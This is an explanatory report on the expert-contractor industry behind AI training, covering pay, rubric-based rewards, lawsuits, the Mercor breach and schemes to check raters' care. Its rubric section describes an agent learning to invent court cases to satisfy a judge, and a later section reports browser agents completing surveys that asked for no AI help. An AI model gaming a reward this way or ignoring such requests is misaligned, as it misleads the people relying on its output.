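Mercor has 30,000 contractors and says it pays them more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (August 2026). That averages about $133 each, or three hours' work at $45 an hour, the most that Mercor offered Katie Williams, a video editor in Houston. Some contractors presumably work full days while others wait for tasks.

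A Wall Street Journal article reprinted in Mint gives much higher rates for some specialists, and EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (October 2026) reports the highest. Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, advertises rates at the low end, according to a lawsuit summarised in Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025).

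| Work | Advertised pay per hour |
|---|---|
| Civil rights lawyer | up to $400 |
| Dermatologist (Mercor) | up to $250 |
| Poet (Mercor) | up to $150 |
| Video editor (Mercor) | up to $45 |
| General AI training tasks (Outlier) | $25 to $40 |

Most of these figures are advertised maximums, so they indicate what a laboratory might pay for a rare skill but give little indication of typical earnings.

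Mercor's annualised gross revenue was about $2 billion in June 2026, up from $760 million four months earlier, according to the Turkish news site Bianet. Bianet gives no source, but its figures are compatible with a ComplianceHub report that Mercor was on pace to exceed $1 billion before the end of March. Gross revenue includes what Mercor pays its contractors. At $4 million a day, that would be about $1.46 billion a year, leaving Mercor with a little over a quarter of what its clients pay. Investors valued the company at $10 billion in October 2025, and by the following summer it was in talks to raise money at a $20 billion valuation.

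Scale AI has recruited people to label images, write example answers and rate chatbots since 2016, and it supplied some of the contractors who trained InstructGPT. Meta had bought a large minority stake in the company by June 2025, at a cost of about $14 billion, according to *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*, an article by King & Siegel, a law firm that represents employees. Meta's stake may make its rivals reluctant to show Scale what they are working on. Surge AI, which recruits through a site called DataAnnotation, has worked for Meta and OpenAI, according to a lawsuit against it. Mercor's clients have included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Contractors don't always know which AI company they are working for.

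### From a rubric to a reward

A doctor paid $250 an hour can't grade every answer a model produces in training. Developers can instead train a reward model on experts' comparisons of answers and use it to grade new ones. Alternatively, an expert can write a rubric listing what a good answer must contain, and a language model, called the judge, checks each new answer against it.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, a paper from Scale AI, set out a simple way to turn the judge's marks into a number. Each criterion has a weight, w, and a mark, c, which is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. For a rubric with k criteria,

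reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

If the weights are positive, the reward ranges from 0 to 1. A test that a program can check, such as whether a sum is right, is the special case with one criterion and a weight of 1.

Suppose that an agent has to read a long lease and write a memo on whether the tenant can leave early. A lawyer writes three criteria:

- The memo identifies the clause that lets the tenant leave (weight 5).
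- It gives the correct deadline for notice (weight 3).
- It cites a court case that supports its reading (weight 2).

One version of the memo gets the clause and the deadline right and says the agent found no relevant case. It scores (5 + 3) / 10 = 0.8. Another version is identical except that it cites a case the agent made up. If the judge checks only whether the memo cites a supporting case, this version scores 10 / 10 = 1, and training will teach the agent to invent cases.

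The lawyer left out the criterion that every case in the memo must exist. Adding it puts the honest memo ahead only if the criterion's weight is more than 2, because the agent gains 2 points by inventing the case. With a weight of 1, the honest memo scores 9/11 (0.82) and the dishonest one still wins with 10/11 (0.91). With a weight of 5, the honest memo scores 13/15 (0.87) and the dishonest one 10/15 (0.67).

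A lawyer who compared the two memos directly might have noticed the false case without being told to look for it. The weighted sum can only reflect problems that the lawyer who wrote the criteria anticipated. The developer may therefore have to keep paying experts to add criteria for new behaviour as the agent learns, just as it may have to keep paying them for comparisons.

The same gap appears in a rubric that Gunjal and colleagues print in full, which grades answers on how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The two most heavily weighted of its seven criteria require the correct formula and a recommendation of about 150 milliequivalents (a unit of dose). But an answer could meet every criterion, also recommend a harmful second drug, and lose no points.

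That rubric does have one practical advantage, since it contains the correct dose. Gunjal and colleagues recommend criteria that a judge can check without specialist knowledge or outside information. The lawyer's missing criterion would not meet that standard, because the judge would have to look up each case. The developer would need to give the judge access to a legal database or ask the lawyer to list the acceptable cases.

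### Tests of rubrics as rewards

Gunjal and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model. They assembled about 20,000 medical questions and a similar number of science questions, each with a rubric averaging 7.5 criteria. OpenAI's models wrote the rubrics from reference answers, because rubrics written by people were scarce. During training, Qwen gave 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini scored them. The training method, GRPO, makes answers that score above their group's average more likely.

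The researchers tried two ways of using the rubric. In one, the judge marked each criterion separately and a program computed the weighted sum. In the other, the judge read the whole rubric and gave the answer a single mark from 1 to 10. The single mark worked better overall, and the researchers describe fixed weights as potentially brittle. A single mark may also reflect a serious fault that the rubric omits, but it is harder to see why an answer received its mark.

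They compared this with training in which the judge gave a mark from 1 to 10 without a rubric. Rubrics improved the score by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. These are relative gains, so a rise from 20 to 26.2 would count as 31%. Using the same general criteria for every question worked less well than writing a rubric for each one.

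The HealthBench result should be treated with some caution because GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing. Qwen may have learned to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly, as well as more about medicine. The gain on the science test is smaller but easier to trust, since a multiple-choice answer is either right or wrong.

Another experiment is more relevant to whether laboratories need professionals to write rubrics. The team trained Qwen on about 3,500 HealthBench questions that had human-written rubrics and tested it on 1,000 others.

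| How the model was trained | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's mark, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's mark, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Human-written rubrics did no better than those a model wrote from a good reference answer. If this holds elsewhere, a laboratory could pay an expert to write or approve one answer and leave the rubric to a model. Expert knowledge still seems to help, because rubrics a model wrote without a reference answer did worse. The paper says that even these rubrics did significantly better than a reference answer alone, but the table shows a difference of only 0.3 percentage points.

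The experiment also gives little support to weighting criteria by importance. Removing the labels that marked criteria as essential, important or optional raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%. Removing the criteria about common mistakes left it at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that models are bad at predicting which mistakes matter, and that this often takes human intuition and expertise. This is a plausible reason to hire professionals, although human-written rubrics showed no clear advantage in their results.

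Rubrics helped small judges most. After training with judges of different sizes, Qwen scored between 0.250 and 0.279 when the judges had rubrics and between 0.220 and 0.254 when they did not. A developer can therefore use a smaller, cheaper judge, which matters when the judge has to mark 16 answers to every question.

All of this concerned written answers, and the researchers say the method still needed testing on tool use and other agent tasks. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) moves towards applying it to such tasks, with guidance from subject experts. A dense reward gives an agent frequent feedback instead of a single verdict at the end, which could help with long tasks like those that were hard to judge in the Playhouse.

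Rubrics can also supplement automatic checks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a study in which using automatic checks for questions with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended ones worked better than using either method alone. Another study used rubrics to penalise false steps in mathematical reasoning that happened to reach the right answer. Professionals may therefore find work even in fields where a program can check the result. But the average scores in these experiments don't measure how often a model exploited a missing criterion.

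### Automated interviews and time tracking

Mercor selects contractors through video interviews conducted by an AI system. The company says a small percentage of applicants also have to share their screens while they work, and it claims to accept 1% to 2% of applicants. According to Bianet, the interview systems that brokers use assess both what people know and how they speak, including their pace and how often they say "um". People with doctorates have complained on Reddit that they could see no pattern in who was hired, though failed applicants are not an impartial source. Fluent speech is a doubtful guide to whether someone can find an error in a spreadsheet. OpenAI tested InstructGPT's raters on labelling and ranking, which was closer to the work they would do.

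Once hired, Mercor's contractors must install time-tracking software. The company says that this ensures they work during the hours they bill and don't use AI to critique AI. A spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that Mercor had caught some contractors doing this, but the article doesn't say how many. In such cases, the laboratory pays a professional's rate for something it could have generated itself, and may train its agent on another model's mistakes. (The next section looks at how common this is among raters.)

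Brokers and their clients also check the submitted work. Contractors on the project Bianet describes worried that they could lose their place over one poorly rated task. Team leaders rarely answered questions about unclear instructions, and some asked contractors not to message them. InstructGPT's contractors, by contrast, could ask the researchers. Experts who can't find out what a criterion means have to guess, so two of them may apply the same rubric differently.

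### Time limits and cancelled projects

Hourly pay gives people a reason to work slowly, so brokers set a time limit for each task, but a limit that is too short can make people rush. Suppose a contractor on $40 an hour needs 45 minutes to write a careful rubric, and the client cuts the limit from an hour to 30 minutes. The contractor earns $20 by stopping at the limit. If the broker refuses to pay for the extra 15 minutes, finishing the rubric also earns $20, or about $27 an hour. If the broker refuses to pay for late work at all, finishing the rubric earns nothing.

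Either way, the contractor does best financially by submitting what is ready after 30 minutes. A rubric submitted then is most likely to lack the parts that take the most thought, such as criteria for mistakes the agent has not yet made. A reviewer might not notice the gaps, because a rubric with four sensible criteria looks much like a finished one.

Bianet interviewed a communications specialist, whom it calls Victoria, about a project like this for a leading AI laboratory. Soon after she started, the client drastically cut the time allowed for each task, and she said contractors received no pay for work that ran over. The number of people on the project also tripled. Tasks disappeared within seconds of appearing, and her work fell from 20 hours a week to three hours in total over her last two weeks. She was not paid for time spent refreshing the page. Someone in that position might accept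 any task that appeared, including one outside their field.

Another contractor, Deniz, worked for the Russian technology company Yandex, which pays less than Mercor but has a reputation for stable projects and good team leaders. His project lasted two years, until he and the rest of his team of 30 learned by email that it was over. Over two years, a team can learn how a client wants difficult cases handled, and the client loses that knowledge when it dismisses everyone. People who expect to be dismissed without notice also have less reason to learn it.

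Fear of a bad rating could affect judgements too. A contractor who thinks an answer is wrong but expects the reviewer to like it may give it a good mark. EVE Online players did something similar when they answered "cytoplasm" because they expected other players to.

These effects on the quality of feedback are plausible, but the evidence for them is indirect. Researchers on the European project Ghost Work have linked unpredictable tasks and poor conditions to distress and burnout, mostly among low-paid workers doing simple tasks. Bianet also cites research from the American Psychological Association in which monitored employees were nearly twice as likely to say their job harmed their mental health. Both findings are about workers' health rather than how accurately they grade.

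*Rubrics as Rewards* comes closest to measuring how a rushed rubric affects training. When Gunjal and colleagues kept only the essential criteria, the trained model's score fell from 37.2% to 34.9%. This suggests that a short rubric is somewhat less useful than a full one. But a model wrote those rubrics, so the experiment doesn't show that experts write shorter ones when they are in a hurry. A broker could test the effect of time pressure by giving similar experts different time limits and training a model on each group's rubrics.

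### What contractors think of the work

Some contractors value the work and its pay. Peter Valdes-Dapena, a journalist who lost his job in 2024 after more than 20 years, spends 20 to 30 hours a week criticising news articles written by AI systems. He finds the work challenging and says it has improved his own writing. He worries that AI could put more people out of work, but doesn't think turning down the job would prevent that. Sara Kubik, a lawyer with her own practice, does the work to add to her income in slow months and finds it rewarding. It has made her more sceptical of grand claims about AI, but she looks forward to giving AI tasks such as screening new clients.

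Others are less enthusiastic. Williams jokes with friends that she is training AI to take her job. She says some colleagues feel uneasy about the work but have few other options. A Mercor spokeswoman said that many experts feel a responsibility to put their knowledge into the models, and that people will still have meaningful work.

Laura Kittel, an academic, objected to her contract because she thought it gave an unnamed client free use of her past and future papers. When she tried to change it, an AI assistant called Melvin told her she could not. Mercor says the contract covers existing work only if the contractor chooses to use it in a project.

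In November 2025, some contractors accused Mercor of dismissing them and then offering them another project at a much lower hourly rate, according to Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI*. Pay cuts like this could drive away the people with the best other job options, who may also be the most skilled.

### Lawsuits over employment status

The brokers treat these workers as independent contractors, who under California law do not have employees' rights to a minimum wage, overtime or paid breaks. If the workers were employees, brokers might have to pay for some of the training and waiting time that is now unpaid. Putting three times as many people on a project as it needs would then cost more.

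Under California's ABC test, a worker is presumed to be an employee unless the company can prove that the worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual business, and runs an independent business doing that kind of work. Clarkson Law Firm's *AI Taskers and Trainers* argues that AI trainers do not meet these conditions, though the firm represents them in court and has an interest in saying so. Screen monitoring and strict time limits help brokers check the work, but they are also evidence of control, which helps contractors argue that they are employees.

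Steve McKinney, a former Outlier worker, sued Scale AI in San Francisco in December 2024. He alleged that the company took screenshots of workers' computers, cut or refused their pay when tasks overran, and moved them to lower-paid projects without notice. Scale disputed the claims. In 2026 it agreed to pay $12.5 million without admitting liability. The settlement covers people who did this work while living in California between December 2020 and February 2026. The court gave it preliminary approval, but it also needs final approval. Because the parties settled, the court did not decide whether the workers were employees.

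Other Scale contractors sued in January 2025, alleging that they had to work with disturbing and often traumatic material without mental health support. Bianet says the $12.5 million settlement covered psychological harm as well as wages. King & Siegel describe it as a settlement of the wage claims and treat the case about disturbing material as separate. Their account is probably more reliable because it gives the terms in detail. The US Department of Labor had also investigated Scale, the staffing firm HireArt and Upwork over possible breaches of federal labour law, but Gazetteer SF reports that the department dropped the case. A Scale spokesperson told Gazetteer SF that feedback from contributors was "overwhelmingly positive".

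A worker filed a similar case against Surge AI in California in May 2025. The complaint accuses the company of deliberately misclassifying its workers to save on labour costs, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025). Bianet described the claims as still open in 2026.

The case against Mercor could affect the most people. A complaint filed in a Texas federal court on 8 May 2026 alleges that the company misclassified more than 30,000 workers to avoid payroll taxes and benefits (Koo, 2026, *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says*). In June, Mercor asked the judge to send the dispute to arbitration (Morse, 2026, *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit*). Arbitration takes place outside the courts, and contracts that require it often make each worker bring a separate claim. If the judge grants Mercor's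 request, a court may never decide how the law applies to these workers as a group.

In July 2026, a further suit in California accused another recruiter of misclassifying thousands of college students and others (Morse, 2026, *AI Training Platform Misclassifies College Workers, Suit Says*). The legal risk therefore extends beyond the three largest companies and workers with professional qualifications.

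### The Mercor data breach

On 27 March 2026, the group TeamPCP tampered with two versions of LiteLLM, a free tool that many companies use to connect their software to AI models. The attack affected thousands of companies, including Mercor, which confirmed it four days later. Another group, Lapsus$, claimed to have four terabytes of Mercor's data, according to *PRIVACY ALERT* (2026), a notice from Schubert Jonckheer & Kolbe, a law firm looking for clients. TechCrunch saw a sample of the allegedly stolen data, which referred to internal messages and included videos that appeared to show contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems.

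By 23 April, Mercor faced at least seven class actions over the breach, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that the breach exposed interview recordings, facial biometric data and screenshots of contractors' computers. ClaimDepot's *Mercor class action alleges AI startup failed to protect data* reports that one complaint alleges the breach affected more than 40,000 people. These may include applicants who never worked for the company. Mercor had collected much of this material to select contractors and check that they were working honestly, so its quality controls also increased the harm a breach could do.

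Some of the complaints go beyond security and allege that Mercor shared data from contractors' computers with clients and used recorded interviews to train AI models. Bloomberg Law reports that one suit relies on an Illinois law that requires employers to get applicants' consent before using AI to analyse video interviews. That suit also names LiteLLM and another supplier, Delve AI, as defendants. Mercor said that it strongly disputed the "speculative claims" in the lawsuits, complied with the law and had responded quickly to the breach. It also hired outside experts to investigate. The cases appear to be at an early stage.

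Meta paused its work with Mercor while it investigated. Futurism suggests that clients were mainly worried about rivals learning how they train their models. A stolen rubric could reveal which tasks a laboratory wants its agent to do and what the laboratory counts as success, and several competing laboratories had used Mercor. But if Bianet's figures are right, Mercor's annualised revenue reached about $2 billion less than three months after Meta's pause, so other clients did not leave in large numbers.

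## Paying for careful work: test questions and bonuses

Mercor's software can record that a contractor spent 40 minutes on a task, but not how much thought went into it. Everyone who buys judgements has this problem of hidden effort, because a careless answer can look the same as a careful one.

A buyer can find careless raters by counting their mistakes on questions that have a right answer. On questions of preference, attentive people can choose different answers, so a buyer who treats disagreement as carelessness will punish some honest raters.

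In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) use a simple model in which a rater considers each comparison properly with probability η and otherwise flips a coin. The buyer wants to estimate η and pay the rater accordingly.

### Checking raters against experts or against themselves

The usual check is to have an expert judge some of the same pairs and count how often the rater agrees. In the model, the chance of agreement is

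P(agree with expert) = (1 + cη) / 2

where c depends on how clear the choices are. If an attentive rater would choose A with probability p and the expert would with probability q, then c for that pair is 4(p − ½)(q − ½), and the buyer averages it over all the pairs. When both probabilities are 70%, c is only 0.16. A rater who is always careful then agrees with the expert 58% of the time, compared with 50% for someone who always flips a coin.

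Liu and colleagues used four existing sets of preference data to estimate how many comparisons an expert would have to check. On three of them, it took 100 to 500 comparisons to reduce the errors to a reasonable level, even with an ideal test based on the exact probability that attentive people would choose each answer. The fourth needed far fewer because most of its pairs had a clear winner. If a rater makes 1,000 comparisons a week, the expert might have to repeat a few hundred of them. A buyer who can afford that could pay the experts to do the rating instead, but would then need a way to check them.

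The researchers propose showing each rater some pairs twice and counting how often the two answers match:

P(same answer twice) = (1 + (1 − δ)η) / 2

Here δ allows for careful people who change their minds. If δ is 0.02, a rater who is always careful gives the same answer to a repeated pair 99% of the time, and one who is careful on 80% of pairs does so 89% of the time. About 60 repeated pairs are enough to distinguish these two raters with less than a 5% chance of misjudging either. If careful people split 70 to 30 on every pair, distinguishing the two by how often they agree with an expert would take about 10,000 pairs.

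This large advantage depends on the assumption that careless raters choose at random. A rater who always picks the longer answer would pass because their choices are perfectly consistent, and so would most raters who paste every pair into the same chatbot. Swapping the two answers when a pair is repeated would expose someone who always clicks on the left, but not someone who goes by length. The check is therefore good at finding random noise but often misses shared biases, which do more harm to a reward model. Liu and colleagues used existing data and simulations rather than paid raters, so we don't know how many careless raters choose at random.

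### From a check to a contract

The researchers use the principal-agent model from economics to work out how to pay for care. In this model, a principal (here, the buyer) hires an agent (the human rater, not the AI) whose effort the principal can't see. The buyer first announces a payment rule, and the rater then chooses how careful to be by weighing the expected pay against the effort. The buyer looks for the rule that gives the best data for the money, given that the rater must prefer the job to turning it down and will choose their own level of care under that rule.

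If the buyer could see raters' effort directly, it could pay for the right amount of effort. With an imperfect check, even a careful rater sometimes fails through bad luck. Most people dislike that risk, so the buyer has to pay them extra to accept it. The buyer wouldn't need to pay extra if raters cared only about their average pay.

Liu and colleagues compare two simple contracts. A bonus contract pays a base amount, plus a fixed sum if the rater passes enough checks. A linear contract pays in proportion to the share of checks passed, much as EVE Online paid players in proportion to their accuracy. As the number of checks, n, grows, the buyer's loss compared with seeing effort directly shrinks in proportion to

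- 1 / √(n log n) under the bonus contract
- 1 / n under the linear contract

Going from 25 checks to 100 would cut the loss to about 42% of its earlier size with a bonus and to 25% with linear pay. According to their proof, no contract can make the loss shrink faster than linear pay does. The bonus does worse because a rater who is almost certain to pass gains little from more care and can relax until failure becomes a real risk, whereas linear pay rewards every improvement. These results only describe how fast the losses shrink, so a buyer with ten checks can't use them to work out which contract is cheaper.

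### An experiment with 90 raters

Golden questions, whose answers the buyer already knows, avoid some of the difficulty with experts because the buyer can choose clear cases. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that the answers should be certain, so that a wrong choice is evidence of carelessness rather than unusual taste. They also argue that golden questions should look like ordinary ones, so that raters treat both the same way.

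To find such questions cheaply, they ran existing preference data through a reward model and kept the pairs on which it was most confident. For the top tenth of pairs by confidence, the model's choice matched the recorded preference more than 90% of the time in most of the six datasets they tried. They suggest that people could then check the selected pairs, which seems wise because a reward model that has learned to favour long answers may be very confident about a pair just because one answer is longer.

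The researchers recruited 90 people on Prolific to choose the safer of two responses to a prompt. Each person made nine comparisons, two of which were golden questions. The researchers told raters that the golden questions would look similar to the others, and promised a bonus worth half the base payment to anyone who got both right. For 45 of the raters, the golden questions were ordinary pairs with a clear answer. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added sentence identifying the question as an attention check and giving the response to select.

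| Type of golden question | Accuracy on the other seven questions: raters who passed | Raters who failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like an ordinary question | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Tells the rater what to select | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The ordinary-looking questions separated good raters from bad ones somewhat better. One reason may be that the added sentence sometimes contradicted the task. In one case, raters were supposed to choose the safer response, but the added sentence instructed them to select one that explained how to hurt a former partner on social media. Someone who judged the responses carefully but skimmed the end of the prompt would have failed the question.

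The evidence is fairly weak, though. The gaps are 0.8 and 0.5 of a question per rater, out of seven questions, and chance could easily produce gaps that small between groups of 45. With only two golden questions, a quarter of people who guessed would have passed. The researchers also chose the other seven questions for their clear answers, so the results may not carry over to close comparisons.

The experiment tested whether golden questions identify careful raters. It did not test whether the bonus made raters more careful, because everyone was offered the same bonus. To measure that effect, the researchers would have needed a group with golden questions and no bonus.

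### What the bonus has to be

We can work out how large a bonus should be in theory. Suppose that a batch of 50 comparisons contains five golden questions, and a rater earns the bonus by getting all five right. A careful rater is right 90% of the time and passes with probability 0.9⁵ = 0.59. A guesser passes with probability 0.5⁵ = 0.03. If judging the whole batch carefully costs the rater $2 of effort, care pays only when

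bonus × (0.59 − 0.03) > $2

so the bonus must be more than about $3.58. A rater who dislikes risk would want more, since even careful people miss the bonus 41% of the time.

If the test allows one mistake, the careful rater passes 92% of the time and the guesser 19%, and the bonus needed falls to $2.74. The buyer pays it more often, so the average cost per careful rater rises from $2.11 to $2.51. But the test is fairer, because far fewer careful raters go unrewarded, and the buyer may be able to offer a lower base payment.

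The calculation changes quickly if raters can recognise the golden questions. The $2 of effort is 4 cents per comparison, so a rater who spots some of the five golden questions can answer those carefully and guess the rest.

| Golden questions recognised | Chance of passing with care on those alone | Bonus needed for care on the whole batch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | $3.58 |
| Three | 18% | $4.61 |
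| Four | 33% | $7.01 |
| All five | 59% | No bonus is enough |

A rater who recognises all five golden questions can put in 20 cents' worth of effort and have the same chance of the bonus as someone who puts in $2 worth. Players found this weakness in EVE Online's control images. The two criteria for golden questions can also conflict, because a pair with an obvious winner stands out when most pairs in the batch are close.

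Raters do even more damage when they share answers. A rater with a list of the correct answers passes every time without reading anything, while an honest, careful rater passes only 59% of the time. Raising the bonus makes the list more valuable. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend using at least a few tens of golden questions, and perhaps a hundred, because a small set leaves the system open to this attack. The buyer also has to replace questions as they leak.

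### Whether higher pay buys accuracy

A higher flat payment doesn't affect any of these sums, because a rater who guesses receives it too. It may attract more or better raters, but once they have accepted the job, it gives them no more reason to be careful.

Raising the fee per comparison can encourage haste. At 10 cents each, a rater who spends a minute on each comparison earns $6 an hour, and one who spends ten seconds earns $36. At 20 cents, they earn $12 and $72. The extra income from rushing doubles from $30 to $60 an hour, so without a check on quality, the buyer will probably get more comparisons rather than better ones.

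Higher pay is more likely to improve accuracy if careless raters lose the job, because a generous rate makes the job more worth keeping. If failing the test means losing future work worth $10 more than the rater's next best option, the threat of dismissal works like a $10 bonus for passing. The buyer still needs good golden questions, and should probably allow a few mistakes, or it will dismiss many careful raters.

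There is little direct evidence on how well this works for preference data. Neither 2025 paper compared pay levels. The Minecraft raters earned more than the organisers had planned, but there was no lower-paid group to compare them with. A buyer could test the effect of pay by giving two groups the same comparisons and golden questions at different rates.

### Raters who use AI models

Some raters can now pass golden questions without care or luck by asking a chatbot. The temptation dates from at least 2023, when Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli reported in *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* that ChatGPT was on average about 25 percentage points more accurate than crowd workers at labelling tweets and news articles. Each label cost less than $0.003, about a thirtieth of the price on Amazon Mechanical Turk.

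If a chatbot is right on 98% of clear-cut pairs, it gets all five golden questions right 90% of the time, compared with 59% for the careful rater in the example above. Raters who hand their work to the chatbot are then more likely to earn the bonus than those who do it carefully themselves.

In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) asked workers on Mechanical Turk to summarise texts, recorded their keystrokes, and ran the summaries through a classifier. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model, an early measurement that caused some alarm. Summarising is easy to hand to a chatbot, and the researchers were unsure whether the result applied to other work.

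More recent figures depend heavily on where the buyer recruits. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They flagged participants who copied the questions and pasted in text from elsewhere, pasted something into every open question, or said they had used AI. This caught 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. Neither pay nor the approval requirement explains the difference, since both groups received $1.25 for a five-minute survey and needed an approval rate above 98%.

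The second figure may include other kinds of fraud. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, which suggests that some were working together or were the same person. Xu and Malkin also could not confirm who had used AI, and their method could not distinguish someone who generated a whole answer with AI from someone who used it only to fix grammar.

A study funded by Prolific found much less chatbot use. The study's detector flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* Andrew Gordon, the Prolific researcher who led the study, thought the flagged responses mostly came from old-fashioned scripted bots, because chatbots gave much better answers. The study mainly looked for surveys completed by software, while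 Xu and Malkin also counted people who pasted in a chatbot's text, which may explain much of the difference. Prolific has a financial interest in a low figure. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had shown that chatbots could complete surveys undetected, pointed out that outsiders can't test the detector.

All of these studies asked people to write something. Raters comparing two answers only have to click, so they might use AI more often because it is so easy, or less often because clicking at random is even easier. The figures are still a good reason to avoid Mechanical Turk for judgements that will train a reward model.

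### How well detection works

Many buyers rely on their own impression of the text to spot answers written by a language model. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowds said they had seen some that came from a language model. Most of the 44 cited a writing style typical of AI as evidence, and only five used automated detectors. Almost 14% of the 44 kept such answers in their data without treating them differently.

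Reading the answers works moderately well for now as a way to spot AI use. In Xu and Malkin's study, two researchers read the responses, and 80% of the people they suspected had also been flagged by the copying and pasting rules or had admitted using AI. But the researchers passed 11 people whom the rules had flagged. Suspected AI users gave longer answers, and when asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of 46 named a scientist, often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci. Only one person among everyone else did.

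None of this helps much with comparisons, because raters click on an answer and leave no writing to check for style. A rater might copy two answers into a chatbot but would have nothing to paste back, so a rule that looks for both copying and pasting would miss it. A rater who takes a screenshot doesn't need to copy. Speed isn't a reliable sign either. The suspected AI users took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for the others, though the difference was not statistically significant.

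Only 67% of suspected AI users answered an ordinary comprehension question correctly, compared with 91% of the others, even though every chatbot that Xu and Malkin tried got it right. The suspected AI users had probably used a chatbot for the written answers and clicked through the multiple-choice questions themselves. If raters behave the same way, golden questions will still catch many of them, at least until it becomes convenient to use a chatbot for multiple-choice questions too.

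Some AI agents can already complete online surveys. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin tested three that operate a web browser. When simply asked to fill out the standard survey, Perplexity's agent completed it in all ten attempts, Claude's in five and Gemini's in none. When the survey asked for answers without AI help, Claude's agent stopped completing it and Perplexity's finished only 7 of 30 attempts. The surveys also asked whether AI had been used, and the agents said yes in 61 of the 63 they completed. A buyer should therefore include both the request and the question, which add almost nothing to the cost. But a rater could tell the agent to lie, and these products may behave differently after an update.

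Disabling copying and pasting was less successful. When Xu and Malkin tried it on Mechanical Turk, they estimated that at least 27.5% of participants still used AI, and 29.4% gave poor answers, such as "yes" to an open question. On Prolific, asking people not to use AI reduced the number of suspected users from four in 50 to none, although a drop that small could be due to chance.

Buyers can also cause the problem themselves by showing raters an AI model's suggestions to save time. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), an experiment with 410 people, the suggestions made raters more confident but no faster, and moved their labels towards the model's. When the researchers tested a model against those labels, its F1 score for some labels was up to 0.56 higher than when they tested it against the labels of unassisted people. A buyer who saw only the assisted labels would greatly overestimate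 how well the model matched human judgement.

A more promising approach for clicks is to measure what a rater adds beyond an AI model's answers. In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025), the buyer collects AI answers to the same questions and groups the questions by those answers. Within each group, the buyer compares how often a rater's answer matches another rater's answer to the same question with how often it matches another rater's answer to a different question.

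Suppose the AI model chooses A on all of 100 pairs, while attentive people all choose A on 80 of them and B on the other 20. A rater who copies the model agrees with an attentive rater 80% of the time, whether or not they are judging the same pair, and so scores zero. An attentive rater agrees with another attentive rater on every shared pair but on only 68% of mismatched pairs (0.8² + 0.2²), and so scores 1 − 0.68 = 0.32. The buyer can calculate these scores without knowing which answers are right.

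Zhang and colleagues tested this method on two existing datasets with simulated cheats. It was the most robust of the methods they compared when the crowd mixed honest raters with cheats who copied an AI model or answered at random on some questions. It can't reliably catch someone who first forms an opinion and then combines it with the model's answer, and detecting that may require checking many answers by hand. The method also depends on the buyer's AI answers resembling those the raters copied, which is harder to ensure when raters can choose from many different models.

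## Paying for honest answers when nobody knows the right one

Golden questions only work when the buyer knows some of the answers in advance, which is often impossible for questions of quality or taste. The buyer does have the other raters' answers, so a natural idea is to pay raters for agreeing with one another. Suppose that two raters watch recordings of an agent and mark each one "good" or "bad". Each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

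0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

Two raters who mark everything "good" without watching agree 100% of the time, so they earn more than the careful pair while doing no work. EVE Online players found a similar strategy when they settled on "cytoplasm" as their answer.

Paying for agreement also discourages careful raters from reporting anything unusual. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) gives the example of an eBay buyer who has a bad experience with a seller with an excellent record. The buyer still expects the next buyer to be satisfied, so would hide the bad experience if eBay paid for agreement. In AI training, the unusual reports may be the most valuable. A rater who notices that a well-written legal memo cites an invented case might expect most other raters to miss it.

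### Subtracting the agreement that costs nothing

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, proposed a fix for cases where each rater judges several items. One intended use was online courses in which students grade each other's work. They thought mixing in assignments with known grades would waste too much effort at the scale needed. A screening test would not be enough, because students might grade carefully until they qualified and then put in less effort.

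Their rule pairs each rater with another who judged the same item. It pays for agreement on that item, minus the agreement between the two raters' answers to different items:

score = agreement on the shared item − agreement on different items

Two raters who always answer "good" agree on everything, so they score 1 − 1 = 0. Raters who toss coins also score zero on average, even if they bias the coin towards the more common answer.

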